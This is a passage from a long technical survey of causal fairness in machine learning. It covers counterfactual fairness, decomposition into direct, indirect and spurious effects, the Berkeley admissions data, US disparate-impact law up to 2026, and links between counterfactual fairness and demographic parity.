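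A harder problem arises when the attribute does affect the outcome. Silva imagines a business owner who faces prejudice from local customers and is therefore more likely to default on a loan. A counterfactually fair prediction reflects how the business would have done without the prejudice, but the prejudice remains after the lender pays out. The owner may end up in debt that a more pessimistic prediction would have prevented.

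Silva accepts that lenders may use an ordinary forecast to screen out extreme cases, and proposes ranking the remaining applicants by counterfactually fair scores. Silva also argues that society should share the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks. Without that support, the objection still largely holds, because the applicant carries a risk that the score understates.

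### Counterfactuals that no experiment can settle

The test-score equation X = U − 10A implicitly assumes that the same U determines a person's score in either group. Belonging to group 1 then lowers everyone's score by exactly 10 points, which no data can confirm.

Suppose a researcher could assign people to groups at random, leaving aside whether that makes sense for race or sex. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, with a mean of 70 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. An applicant in group 1 scores 70. If a single background factor determines the score a person would get in each group, this applicant would have scored 80 in group 0. But the two scores might instead be unrelated, as they would be if group membership changed which teachers and opportunities a person had. The applicant's score in group 0 would then follow that group's distribution,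 with a 31% chance of falling below 65.

The model that accepts people when X + 10A is at least 65 is counterfactually fair in the first case. In the second case, it accepts this applicant but might have rejected the same person in group 0. The experiment gives identical results in both cases because each participant reveals only one of the two scores. Silva argues more generally that an experiment can establish the distribution of each version of a feature but not the correlation between them, and that whether a model is counterfactually fair depends on that correlation. Silva uses this argument to reject a claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.

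Kusner and colleagues call assumptions of this kind "in general unfalsifiable" and treat them as provisional conjectures. They still prefer such assumptions to a requirement about average effects, which can hide opposite effects on individuals, as in Loftus and colleagues' coin-flip example. Denying that the average hides such effects is also a claim about individual counterfactuals, but that does not make a verdict based on these assumptions more certain.

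### Unmeasured confounding

A causal model can also be wrong because it omits a common cause of two variables. Family wealth, for instance, might raise both college grades and exam scores without appearing in the data. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) measure how much such an omission could undermine counterfactual fairness.

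One test of how a hidden confounder affects counterfactual fairness starts with a fair predictor built on a causal model that assumes the error terms for different features are independent. A second causal model is then fitted in which the error terms have a chosen correlation, which represents the confounder. This second model generates each person's counterfactual features, and the predictor processes them as if the first model were true. The average squared change in the predictor's output measures unfairness, and it is zero if the first model was right.

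The analyst usually cannot determine the true correlation from the data, so they try a range of values. This is a simple search with two features, but with more, an algorithm looks for the combination of correlations, up to a set limit, that causes the most unfairness. The analyst can also find the correlation at which unfairness becomes unacceptable and ask experts whether that correlation is plausible.

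On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit in the model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the last. They found a similar curve when they used a survey of National Health Service staff in the United Kingdom to predict health from three measures of satisfaction at work.

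In both datasets, the fair predictor scored better than two ordinary predictors even under strong confounding. However, Kilbertus and colleagues scored the fair predictor by how far its output moved when race changed, and the ordinary predictors by how far their outputs were from the fair predictor's for the same people. An ordinary predictor could therefore score badly just by differing from the fair predictor, so the result does not show that the fair predictor stays fairer when its causal model is wrong.

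### Several causal models at once

Experts may disagree about the causal graph. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) look for one predictor that is acceptable under several competing causal models.

Requiring exact fairness under every proposed causal model is usually too strict. Suppose one expert thinks that being in group 1 lowers a person's test score by 10 points, and another thinks it lowers the score by 4. A rating that is fair under both models must treat someone in group 1 who scored 60 the same as people in group 0 who scored 70 and 64. Those two people in group 0 must therefore get the same rating, and so must any two people in group 0 whose scores differ by 6. If the rating never falls as the score rises, it must be the same for everyone.

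Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference, ε, between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. In the example, the rating X + 7A changes by 3 points under either expert's model, so it is acceptable if ε is 3. Where a causal model includes chance, they also allow a probability δ that the difference is larger than ε. Their training method adds a penalty for each person and each causal model:

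max(0, |actual prediction − counterfactual prediction| − ε)

The penalty is zero while the difference stays within ε. A larger weight on the penalty makes the predictor fairer but usually less accurate, so the chosen weight is the smallest that keeps 95% of people within the limits under every model. Averaging the fair predictors from different models was rejected because the average could be unfair under every model.

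They tested the method on the law school data with the Level 2 and Level 3 models, and on the COMPAS data with two graphs that differed by a few arrows. Tighter limits made predictions less accurate on both datasets. On the COMPAS data, the method was still clearly more accurate than a constant prediction when the limits were strict.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models, and that getting this list is the real difficulty. The objection is sound, because the method protects against disagreement among the listed models but not against a mistake they all share.

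### Working without a known graph

Causal discovery algorithms estimate the causal graph from data. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and several graphs often fit the same data equally well. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) therefore audit a trained model against many graphs. They resample the data repeatedly, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect every graph it does not rule out. For each graph, they fit equations, generate counterfactual people and count how many predictions switch.

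In a test with invented data, they measured what share of people with a negative prediction would have got a positive one if A had changed from 0 to 1. The results for one classifier depended heavily on what they told the algorithm about A and the two features:

| Outside knowledge | Average share switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0 to 68% |
| Neither feature can cause A | 60% | 50 to 71% |
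| A does not directly affect the first feature | 0.3% | 0 to 5% |

The data alone were compatible with both no unfairness and a great deal of it. Adding outside knowledge narrowed the range, but different assumptions pointed to opposite conclusions, so an auditor who wrongly rules out an arrow in the causal graph can reach a confident but wrong answer.

Valério and colleagues analysed the COMPAS data on the assumption that race, age and sex come before criminal history. Under that assumption, three classifiers trained without race would have changed their prediction from no re-offending to re-offending for between 27% and 42% of white defendants, had those defendants been Black. For one classifier, the lower and upper bounds of the interval were both 28.8%. The interval covers only uncertainty about which causal graph is right, assuming linear equations and no hidden variables. It excludes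 uncertainty from the confounding that Kilbertus and colleagues studied and from the untestable link between a person's actual and counterfactual versions.

Other methods learn a fair predictor without requiring the user to supply a causal graph. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* trains a neural network to produce a summary of each person that is statistically independent of race, then generates counterfactual people from the summary. It assumes that nothing causes the protected attribute, and that the label relates to its true causes in the same way in every group. On the law school data, its error was 0.909, the same as for a predictor that left race out, and its predictions changed much less with race. This change was again measured with the Level 2 model from Kusner and colleagues. They had warned, about an earlier method of this type, that making a summary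 independent of the attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

The same paper shows why an auditor should not choose a causal graph by the accuracy of the resulting predictions. In simulated data, giving one of the older methods a wrong graph lowered its prediction error from 1.34 to 1.30 but raised its measured unfairness from 3.07 to 3.79.

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) train a single model, FairPFN, on about 1.5 million synthetic causal systems. Each system produces a dataset in which a protected attribute influences the features and label, plus a second set of labels with that influence removed. The model learns to predict the second set of labels from the original dataset. A user can then supply an ordinary table and say which column is the protected attribute, and FairPFN makes predictions without further training.

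Robertson and colleagues tested the method on 600 synthetic datasets for which they knew the true causal effects. On 40% of them, no competing method beat it on either accuracy or the remaining effect of the protected attribute without doing worse on the other. It did worst on datasets with fewer than 250 people. On the law school data and a census income dataset, the average remaining effect was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change for any individual was under 0.05 in the law school data and under 0.2 in the census data. The results on these two real datasets depend on causal graphs that the researchers assumed.

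FairPFN does not require the user to draw a causal graph, but its designers built causal assumptions into the synthetic systems used to train it. Each system has one binary protected attribute, which no other variable causes. When another variable does cause the attribute, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier and does not remove the attribute's effect. It also does not correct for attributes that the user has not named. On the law school data, removing the effect of race made predictions more strongly related to sex.

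In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) use a trained predictor to produce a set of plausible labels for each person that stays the same whichever group the person belongs to. Their proof keeps the older assumptions that features and group together determine the background factors exactly, and that those factors are independent of the group. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses interventional fairness, which constrains the effects of interventions, when the causal graph is only partly known. This requirement avoids assumptions about how two versions of the same person are related, but it misses individual effects that cancel out on average.

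## Direct, indirect and spurious effects of group membership

Counterfactual fairness rules out every causal influence of a protected attribute on a prediction, but most people object to only some of these influences. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of a hiring system that may favour applicants with certain political beliefs. An applicant's beliefs affect where they live and how much community service they do, and the system uses both facts. An employer can justify preferring applicants with a strong record of service because it is evidence of how well they will suit the job. A preference for certain addresses is much harder to justify. The two routes have the same structure in the causal graph, from belief to a recorded fact to the decision. People accept only the route through service because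 they regard service, unlike address, as a good reason to hire someone.

Part of a gap may not be an effect of the attribute. In the same example, richer applicants tend to be more conservative and to have attended more reputable universities. The system would then select conservatives more often even if applicants' beliefs had no effect on anything. Binkyte and colleagues think this part should not count as discrimination. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, call it "spurious discrimination" and argue that auditors should measure it. They imagine a company that hires only people with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The company hires no believers, although its decisions do not depend on religion or on anything that religion affects. Measures of causal effect are then about zero and miss a gap of 100 percentage points.

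### Splitting a gap into three parts

Measuring each part requires a counterfactual in which a person belongs to one group along some causal routes and to another along the rest. Let A be 0 for men and 1 for women, and let M be the mediators, such as choice of department. M(a) is the value M would have if the person belonged to group a. Ŷ(a, M(a′)) is the prediction if the model treated the person as a member of group a while the mediators had the values they would take in group a′. If the person belongs to group a along every route, the prediction is Ŷ(a).

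Judea Pearl defined the natural direct effect of changing from group 0 to group 1 as

P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)

and the natural indirect effect as

P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)

The direct effect is the change in a model's output when the model treats people as members of the other group but their mediators stay the same. The indirect effect is the change when the mediators shift to the values they would have had in the other group but the model still treats people as members of their original group. Both effects are called "natural" because each person's mediators take the values they would have had in one group or the other. A controlled direct effect instead sets the mediator to the same value for everyone, for example by placing everyone in the same department.

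Zhang and Bareinboim define versions of these effects for people who actually belong to one group, and add a spurious effect. Their formula links four rates:

R₁ = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0), the rate for men

R₂ = P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1), the rate women would have had as men

R₃ = P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1), the rate women would have had if the model had treated them as men but their mediators had stayed as they were

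R₄ = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), the rate for women

The gap between women and men is then

R₄ − R₁ = (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃)

The terms on the right are the spurious, indirect and direct effects, in that order. Any difference between R₂ and R₁ must come from background differences between the people in the two groups, because both rates describe people living as men. The formula holds for every causal model, since R₂ and R₃ cancel out. Zhang and Bareinboim write the direct effect as minus the effect of the reverse change, from woman to man, which gives the same number.

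Here are the results for the two invented admission tables:

| | Table 1 | Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R₁: men | 52% | 28% |
| R₂: women, had they been men | 52% | 28% |
| R₃: women treated as men, in their own departments | 28% | 52% |
| R₄: women | 28% | 28% |
| Spurious effect | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | −24 points | +24 points |
| Direct effect | 0 | −24 points |

R₂ equals R₁ because neither case has any confounding. R₃ comes from applying the men's admission rates to the women's choice of departments. In Table 2, 80 women applied to department E, which admitted 60% of the men, and 20 applied to department H, which admitted 20% of the men. At those rates the university would have admitted 48 + 4 = 52 of the 100 women, but it admitted only 28. The direct effect of 24 points against women cancels the 24-point advantage they gained by applying mostly to the easier department. Zhang and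 Bareinboim simulated a more extreme case, in which opposing direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each left a gap of less than one point.

The size of the direct effect depends on whose mediators the analyst holds fixed. If the men in Table 2 had kept their own departments but faced the women's admission rates, the university would have admitted 22 of them instead of 28. This direct effect is only 6 points because the unequal treatment occurs in department E, where few men applied. The 24-point figure measures what the women who applied lost, which is usually what a complaint is about. In a linear model the two figures agree.

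### The Berkeley admissions data

In 1973 Berkeley considered 12,763 applicants for graduate study in 101 departments. The gap between men and women was about 10 percentage points across the whole campus. The 14-point gap that Plečko and Bareinboim use matches the six largest departments, labelled A to F here:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
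| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 44.5% | 30.4% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

More than half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. If the women had applied to the departments they chose but been admitted at the men's rates in those departments, about 30.2% of them would have been admitted, almost exactly the actual figure. If there is no confounding, the direct effect is therefore close to zero and the 14-point gap is indirect.

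Holding the men's departments fixed instead gives a direct effect of about 7 percentage points in favour of women, mostly because of department A. A worked example from the University of Pennsylvania weights each department by its total number of applicants, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. The original 1975 analysis by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell also found a small bias in favour of women after allowing for department. Some retellings say that Berkeley was sued, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) concludes that there was no such lawsuit.

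*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) takes up an exchange between Bickel and the statistician William Kruskal, who objected to the original analysis. Kruskal pointed out that comparing men and women within departments can mislead if something else, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both department choice and admission.

Suppose, for example, that 200 men and 200 women apply to a Californian university, and half of each sex come from California. One department prefers Californians and the other prefers people from elsewhere. Each woman applies to the department that prefers people from her area, while the men from each area split evenly between the two departments. Each department admits 60% of the men from its preferred area and 20% of the other men, which is 40% of its male applicants overall. It also admits 40% of its female applicants,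 all of whom come from its preferred area. Both departments therefore admit men and women at the same rate, but each woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of a man from the same area who applied to the same department.

Bhadane and colleagues asked whether the Berkeley data could have arisen without any direct effect of sex if hidden factors like this were possible. For each department, their test compares the share of all male applicants who applied there and got in with the same share for women, and takes the larger. It does the same for those who applied there and did not get in, then adds the two results. A sum above 1 would prove a direct effect, given their other assumptions. The largest sum in the table above is about 0.32, so the data are compatible with no direct effect. They are also compatible with a very large one, since the bounds used in the paper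 allow the direct effect in department A to be anywhere from 84 points against women to 80 points in their favour. Bhadane and colleagues call fairness at Berkeley "undecidable" from these data.

The test was almost certain to give this result, because applicants were spread over six departments and no department received a large enough share. An investigator would need information on applicants' qualifications, residence and anything else that affected both choices to settle the question.

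Even if the whole gap is indirect, whether department choice excuses it depends partly on why women chose the departments they did. The original study pointed to their earlier schooling, which the university did not control. But some departments may have advertised in ways that discouraged women, or had a reputation for treating them badly. If so, the university shares responsibility for the 14-point gap. Some philosophers and social scientists also argue that such choices are part of what it means to belong to a sex, which would undermine the idea of a separate path through department choice.

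### Deciding which routes count

In 2017 Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed terms for mediators that people accept and mediators that they do not. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way the user accepts, such as the record of community service. A model shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path leads from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences and that the model should not rely on, such as the address. A model is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy, V, to different values leaves the chance of a positive prediction unchanged:

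P(Ŷ = 1 | do(V = v)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(V = v′)) for all v and v′

An auditor looking for unresolved discrimination treats every path as suspect until someone defends it, whereas one looking for proxy discrimination accepts every path until someone objects to it. The model in Table 1 has no unresolved discrimination if department is a resolving variable. If department is a proxy, the model has proxy discrimination, because moving an applicant from H to E raises the chance of admission from 20% to 60%.

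Binkyte and colleagues say that one acceptable mediator anywhere on a path is enough to justify the whole path, which is a generous rule. Suppose race affects where a child lives, the neighbourhood affects the child's grades, and a university considers grades a legitimate basis for admission. Under this rule, any effect of race on admission that passes through grades would count as justified, including the effects of segregated housing.

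Other criteria measure how much of the effect passes along particular paths. A path-specific effect is the difference in outcome between changing the attribute along the chosen paths only and leaving it unchanged everywhere. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser (2018) let the user mark some paths as unfair, then require the average effect along them to stay within small limits. Silvia Chiappa (2019) applies the idea to individuals, treating a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair paths alone.

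Bhadane and colleagues point out that averages can hide unfairness. If one department favours men and another favours women, the average direct effect can be zero even though both discriminate. Chiappa's criterion would detect this, but it needs the stronger assumptions about individual counterfactuals that make counterfactual fairness so difficult to verify.

The choice of paths also determines whom an auditor compares a person with. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) discusses who the white counterpart of a student called Jamal would be. One candidate is Greg, who attends a nearby, mostly white school and whose grades reflect the national gap between Black and white students. Greg is the right comparison only for someone who objects to the influence of race on schooling and grades. Someone who objects only to direct discrimination would compare Jamal with a white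 student at the same school with the same grades.

### The standard fairness model

Drawing a complete causal graph is difficult, so Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template called the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts the recorded variables into four groups: the attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators M and the outcome. The attribute and the confounders may each influence the mediators and the outcome, and the mediators may influence the outcome. The analyst does not need to know how the variables within a group affect one another.

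An analyst can estimate all three effects from ordinary records under certain assumptions. The attribute must not influence any of the confounders. Hidden factors may link the attribute to the confounders, but no other hidden factor may influence variables of more than one type (attribute, confounder, mediator or outcome). The state of residence in Kruskal's example would break this assumption because it affects both a mediator and the outcome. The data must also include members of both groups at each relevant combination of confounders and mediators.

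The direct effect, R₄ − R₃, is then the sum over all values z and m of

[P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, m, z) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, m, z)] × P(m, z | A = 1)

In words, the analyst compares women with men who have the same mediators and confounders, and averages the differences according to how common each combination is among women. The indirect effect keeps the men's success rates and changes the distribution of mediators:

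P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, m, z) × [P(m | A = 1, z) − P(m | A = 0, z)] × P(z | A = 1)

The spurious effect keeps both the men's success rates and the men's mediators and changes only the distribution of confounders:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, m, z) × P(m | A = 0, z) × [P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)]

Each of these expressions also needs summing over z and m. They contain only observed frequencies, so any standard prediction method can estimate them.

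An auditor can measure the direct effect in a trained model without any assumptions about society. The auditor obtains R₃ with an attribute-swap test, which changes the recorded sex to male in the women's actual applications. If sex is not an input to the model, the direct effect is zero and the whole gap comes from other inputs. Estimating R₂ still requires causal assumptions, because R₂ depends on which departments the women would have chosen if they had been men.

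An analyst who has only records of decisions is in a weaker position, because "direct" then means "not through any mediator in the records". Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, studied 466,566 records of home loans in Washington State from 2016. The acceptance rate for Asian applicants was within 0.5 percentage points of the rate for everyone else. The decomposition gave a direct effect of 3 points against Asian applicants, mostly offset by indirect and spurious effects of 0.9 and 1.7 points in their favour. The analysis included only income and loan amount as mediators. If lenders also relied on credit history, and it differed between groups in ways that income and loan amount did not capture, its influence would appear as a direct effect of race.

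### One dataset, two causal graphs

An analysis of the Adult income data, a standard set of United States census records, shows how much the result can depend on the causal graph. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that calculates the effects under the standard fairness model and uses a language model to write up the results. The paper decomposes the gap between women and men in the chance of earning no more than $50,000 a year twice, with a different set of variables each time. Positive numbers mean that women do worse.

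| | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Family relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Weekly hours | Weekly hours, occupation |
| Gap | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Indirect and spurious effects together | About 3 points | 17.9 points |

Under the first graph, most of the gap is a direct effect of sex. Under the second, the direct effect almost vanishes and the spurious effect is 16.8 points, nearly all of it from family relationship. Berarducci and colleagues interpret the second result as showing no substantial discrimination.

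That interpretation assumes that family relationship is a confounder, and therefore that sex does not influence it. But the categories in the data include "husband" and "wife", so the variable partly records sex itself. Within these categories, there are almost no women to compare with the husbands and almost no men to compare with the wives, which violates the requirement that both groups appear at each combination of confounder values. If the analyst treated family relationship as a mediator instead, most of the 16.8 points would become an indirect effect, and someone would have to decide whether an employer may pay wives less than husbands. The first graph also has problems because it omits family relationship and occupation, so their influence can end up in the direct effect, and because it assumes that sex does not affect education.

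With race, too, it can be hard to decide whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder. Kohankhaki and colleagues found that white people in the Adult data were 10.4 percentage points more likely than others to earn over $50,000. They attributed 1.5 points to a direct effect, 3.2 to indirect effects and 5.7 to spurious effects. Their confounders included marital status, which race may well influence through income, housing or imprisonment. Binkyte and colleagues treat home address as a mediator, but Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder. If a bank refused to lend in mostly Black neighbourhoods, the resulting gap would be indirect under the first classification and spurious under the second. An audit should therefore report how it classified each variable and how the effects change when a disputed variable is reclassified.

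### Causal paths and legal doctrines

United States law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an organisation treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy falls more heavily on one group even if nobody intended it. Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with the direct effect, and disparate impact with the gap in outcomes that remains after excluding the parts that run through variables the organisation has a good reason to use. In these terms, Table 2 suggests disparate treatment despite the equal overall rates, and Table 1 raises a question of disparate impact.

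Direct effects correspond only imperfectly to disparate treatment because intent also matters. An employer who rejects applicants from certain addresses to exclude Black applicants discriminates intentionally, even though race has no direct effect on the decision. An auditor who finds no direct effect therefore cannot rule out disparate treatment.

Business necessity works somewhat like a resolving variable. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* explains that a lending policy with a disparate impact is lawful only if the lender needs it to achieve legitimate business interests and no less discriminatory alternative exists. A decomposition can help assess necessity by showing, for example, how much of the gap runs through income. Finding out whether a different policy would have worked as well with a smaller gap requires building and comparing alternative models, because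 the decomposition cannot show this.

Courts also test for but-for causation, asking whether the result would have been different without the protected characteristic. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case on sex discrimination at work, the Supreme Court described the test as changing "one thing at a time" and seeing whether the outcome changes. This wording is closer to the direct effect, found by changing only an applicant's sex, than to the total effect, found by also changing everything that sex influenced. In Table 1, changing only an applicant's sex would make no difference, although some of the women would have chosen the easier department if they had been men.

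The lawsuit over admissions at Harvard depended partly on which variables to hold fixed. An expert for the plaintiffs estimated that a certain Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 36% chance if he had been white and otherwise the same. Harvard's expert controlled for more variables, including interview performance, and found that the disparity disappeared. Holding interview ratings fixed would hide part of the effect of race if race influenced how interviewers rated applicants, but leaving them out would exaggerate the effect if the ratings measured real differences relevant to admission.

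Zhang and Bareinboim also suggest a numerical meaning for "narrowly tailored", a standard that courts have applied to affirmative action. If indirect and spurious effects put a group 10 points behind, a direct preference of up to 10 points would qualify, and anything larger would reverse the gap. This is not a legal rule, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's use of race in admissions.

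### Disparate-impact enforcement in 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Trump also told the Attorney General in the order to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

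Dorsey's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators on September 15, 2025 to close all pending charges based on disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the commission's earlier guidelines on disparate impact were unlawful. One of its reasons, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), was that the guidelines could pressure employers to consider race in order to avoid claims.

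In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau completed a rule that ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule was to take effect 90 days after publication, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the Federal Trade Commission will not enforce disparate impact either.

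Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the National Law Review lists similar rules from the transportation, agriculture and labor departments in June and July 2026. These changes matter more than they would under a law that lets private individuals sue over disparate impact. According to the National Law Review, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot do so under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

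Baker Donelson notes that an executive order generally does not change the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, in 1991, so workers can still bring private claims. States including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

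On January 14, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed ending its disparate-impact regulation (Rusovki and Silver, 2026, *Next Steps For Fair Housing Enforcement As HUD Backs Out*). It had not completed the change by mid-August. The Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), so withdrawing the regulation would not abolish them. A mortgage lender whose model produces an unjustified indirect gap may therefore still face a disparate-impact claim under the housing law, even if it faces none under the credit law.

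## When statistical and causal definitions agree

Anyone with a table of groups and predictions can check demographic parity, but counterfactual fairness depends on assumptions that no data can confirm. If the two were equivalent, auditors could skip those assumptions. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that they are nearly equivalent. They claim that every counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity, and that any model satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. The first claim holds under conditions that often fail, and the second is false in any sense that would help an auditor.

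### From counterfactual fairness to parity

A model that is counterfactually fair with respect to sex would accept women at the same rate if they had been men. If there is no confounding, that counterfactual rate equals the acceptance rate of actual men. The model therefore accepts women and men at the same rate, which is demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues discussed a version of this link in an appendix to their original paper on counterfactual fairness.

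Rosenblatt and Witter state the condition as independence between background factors and the protected attribute, and they treat it as part of counterfactual fairness. Silva accepts the implication only for this special case. The implication does not extend to the variant that exempts acceptable routes. In the first invented admission table, a university that regards department choice as an acceptable route satisfies that variant while admitting 52% of men and 28% of women.

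Confounding can also make a counterfactually fair classifier violate equalized odds. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies photographs of faces, where "sex" means visible features such as a beard or a jawline. Hair length is correlated with these features, but they do not cause it, so a counterfactual photograph of a woman as a man would keep her long hair. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men have long hair, and a classifier predicts a smile whenever it detects long hair. Changing the sex of a face never changes the prediction, so the classifier is counterfactually fair. But it predicts a smile for 80% of women and 20% of men. If hair length has nothing to do with smiling, the classifier violates equalized odds by 60 percentage points. Jung and colleagues prove that the violation of equalized odds in such cases cannot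 exceed the largest change that hair length can make to the predictions, averaged over the features that reflect the label.

### Why parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness

For their second claim, Rosenblatt and Witter start with a model that satisfies demographic parity and treat its prediction as the background factor. They require this factor to be independent of group membership, and demographic parity ensures that it is. A new model that outputs this factor is counterfactually fair, because changing someone's group leaves background factors unchanged.

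A university that admits the top half of the men and the bottom half of the women satisfies demographic parity. Under this construction, admission becomes a background trait of each applicant, so the university counts as counterfactually fair. But if talent determines a person's rank in either group, every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other sex.

Rosenblatt and Witter say they start with only a predictor and can build a causal model of their choice. Their theorem therefore shows that some causal model makes the predictions fair, but not that the true one does. Silva objects that they confuse a mathematical construct with a real cause, and points out that an adversary could choose a different causal model that explains the data equally well but makes the same predictions unfair.

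Silva's own counterexample standardises a score within each group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

Here μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of scores in the person's group. If scores are normally distributed, the standardised score has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. Silva also assumes no confounding, which is the most favourable case for the claim.

Counterfactual fairness requires each person's standardised score to stay the same in the other group. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores a person would get in the two groups. If the two scores are jointly normal, someone with a standardised score of z would have a standardised score in the other group with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². That score is certain to equal z only if ρ = 1, which no data can establish.

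The earlier rule that accepts people when X + 10A is at least 65 is equivalent to a threshold of −0.5 on this standardised score. It accepts 69% of each group whatever the value of ρ. But for the applicant in group 1 who scored 70, the chance that the rule would have rejected the same person in group 0 depends on ρ:

| Correlation between the two scores (ρ) | Chance of rejection in the other group |
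|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0 | 31% |

Under some causal assumptions, the statistical and causal definitions appear to agree. Suppose X = A + U, with the same U for a person in either group. Any linear combination of A and X that satisfies parity is then a multiple of X − A, which depends only on U and is therefore counterfactually fair. But, as Silva points out, the equation already assumes that ρ is 1.

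### Three causal settings

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) identify settings where a particular statistical criterion matches counterfactual fairness. They divide a person's features into those the protected attribute affects and those it does not. A counterfactually fair model uses only the unaffected features, so the matching criterion depends on how the unaffected features relate to the attribute and the label in the data.

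The causal graph shows which variables can be associated. An association can pass along a path of arrows in either direction, but it stops at a variable that two arrows on the path both point into, unless the analyst holds that variable fixed or the data include only cases with a certain value of it.

The first setting is measurement error. Suppose race does not affect whether people commit crimes but affects whether the authorities record those crimes. In the causal graph, arrows run from the features unaffected by race to actual crime, from actual crime to recorded crime, and from race to recorded crime. Race may also affect other features, such as past convictions. The only path between the unaffected features and race is blocked at recorded crime, where two arrows meet, so the unaffected features are independent of race and counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity. Equalized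 odds compares people with the same recorded label, which opens the path. For example, among people with no recorded crime, the group that police watch less includes more undetected offenders.

The second setting is selection on the label. A hospital has laboratory results only for people who were tested, and both disease and wealth make testing more likely. Disease is also causally linked to the laboratory results, which wealth does not affect. Because the data include only tested people, the results are associated with wealth. This association passes through disease, so it disappears among people with the same disease status. Counterfactual fairness therefore matches equalized odds.

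The third setting is selection on predictors. A bank has repayment data only for its own customers. Financial records influence repayment, and both the records and the protected attribute influence who becomes a customer. Among customers, the attribute is associated with repayment only through the records. Customers with the same record are therefore equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to, and counterfactual fairness matches calibration.

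Here is an invented example of each setting, in which the model gives a positive prediction to everyone with one unaffected feature:

- **Crime:** Each group has 1,000 people, of whom 400 have the feature. Half of those 400 commit a crime, as do 10% of the others. The authorities record 40% of crimes in group 0 and 80% in group 1.
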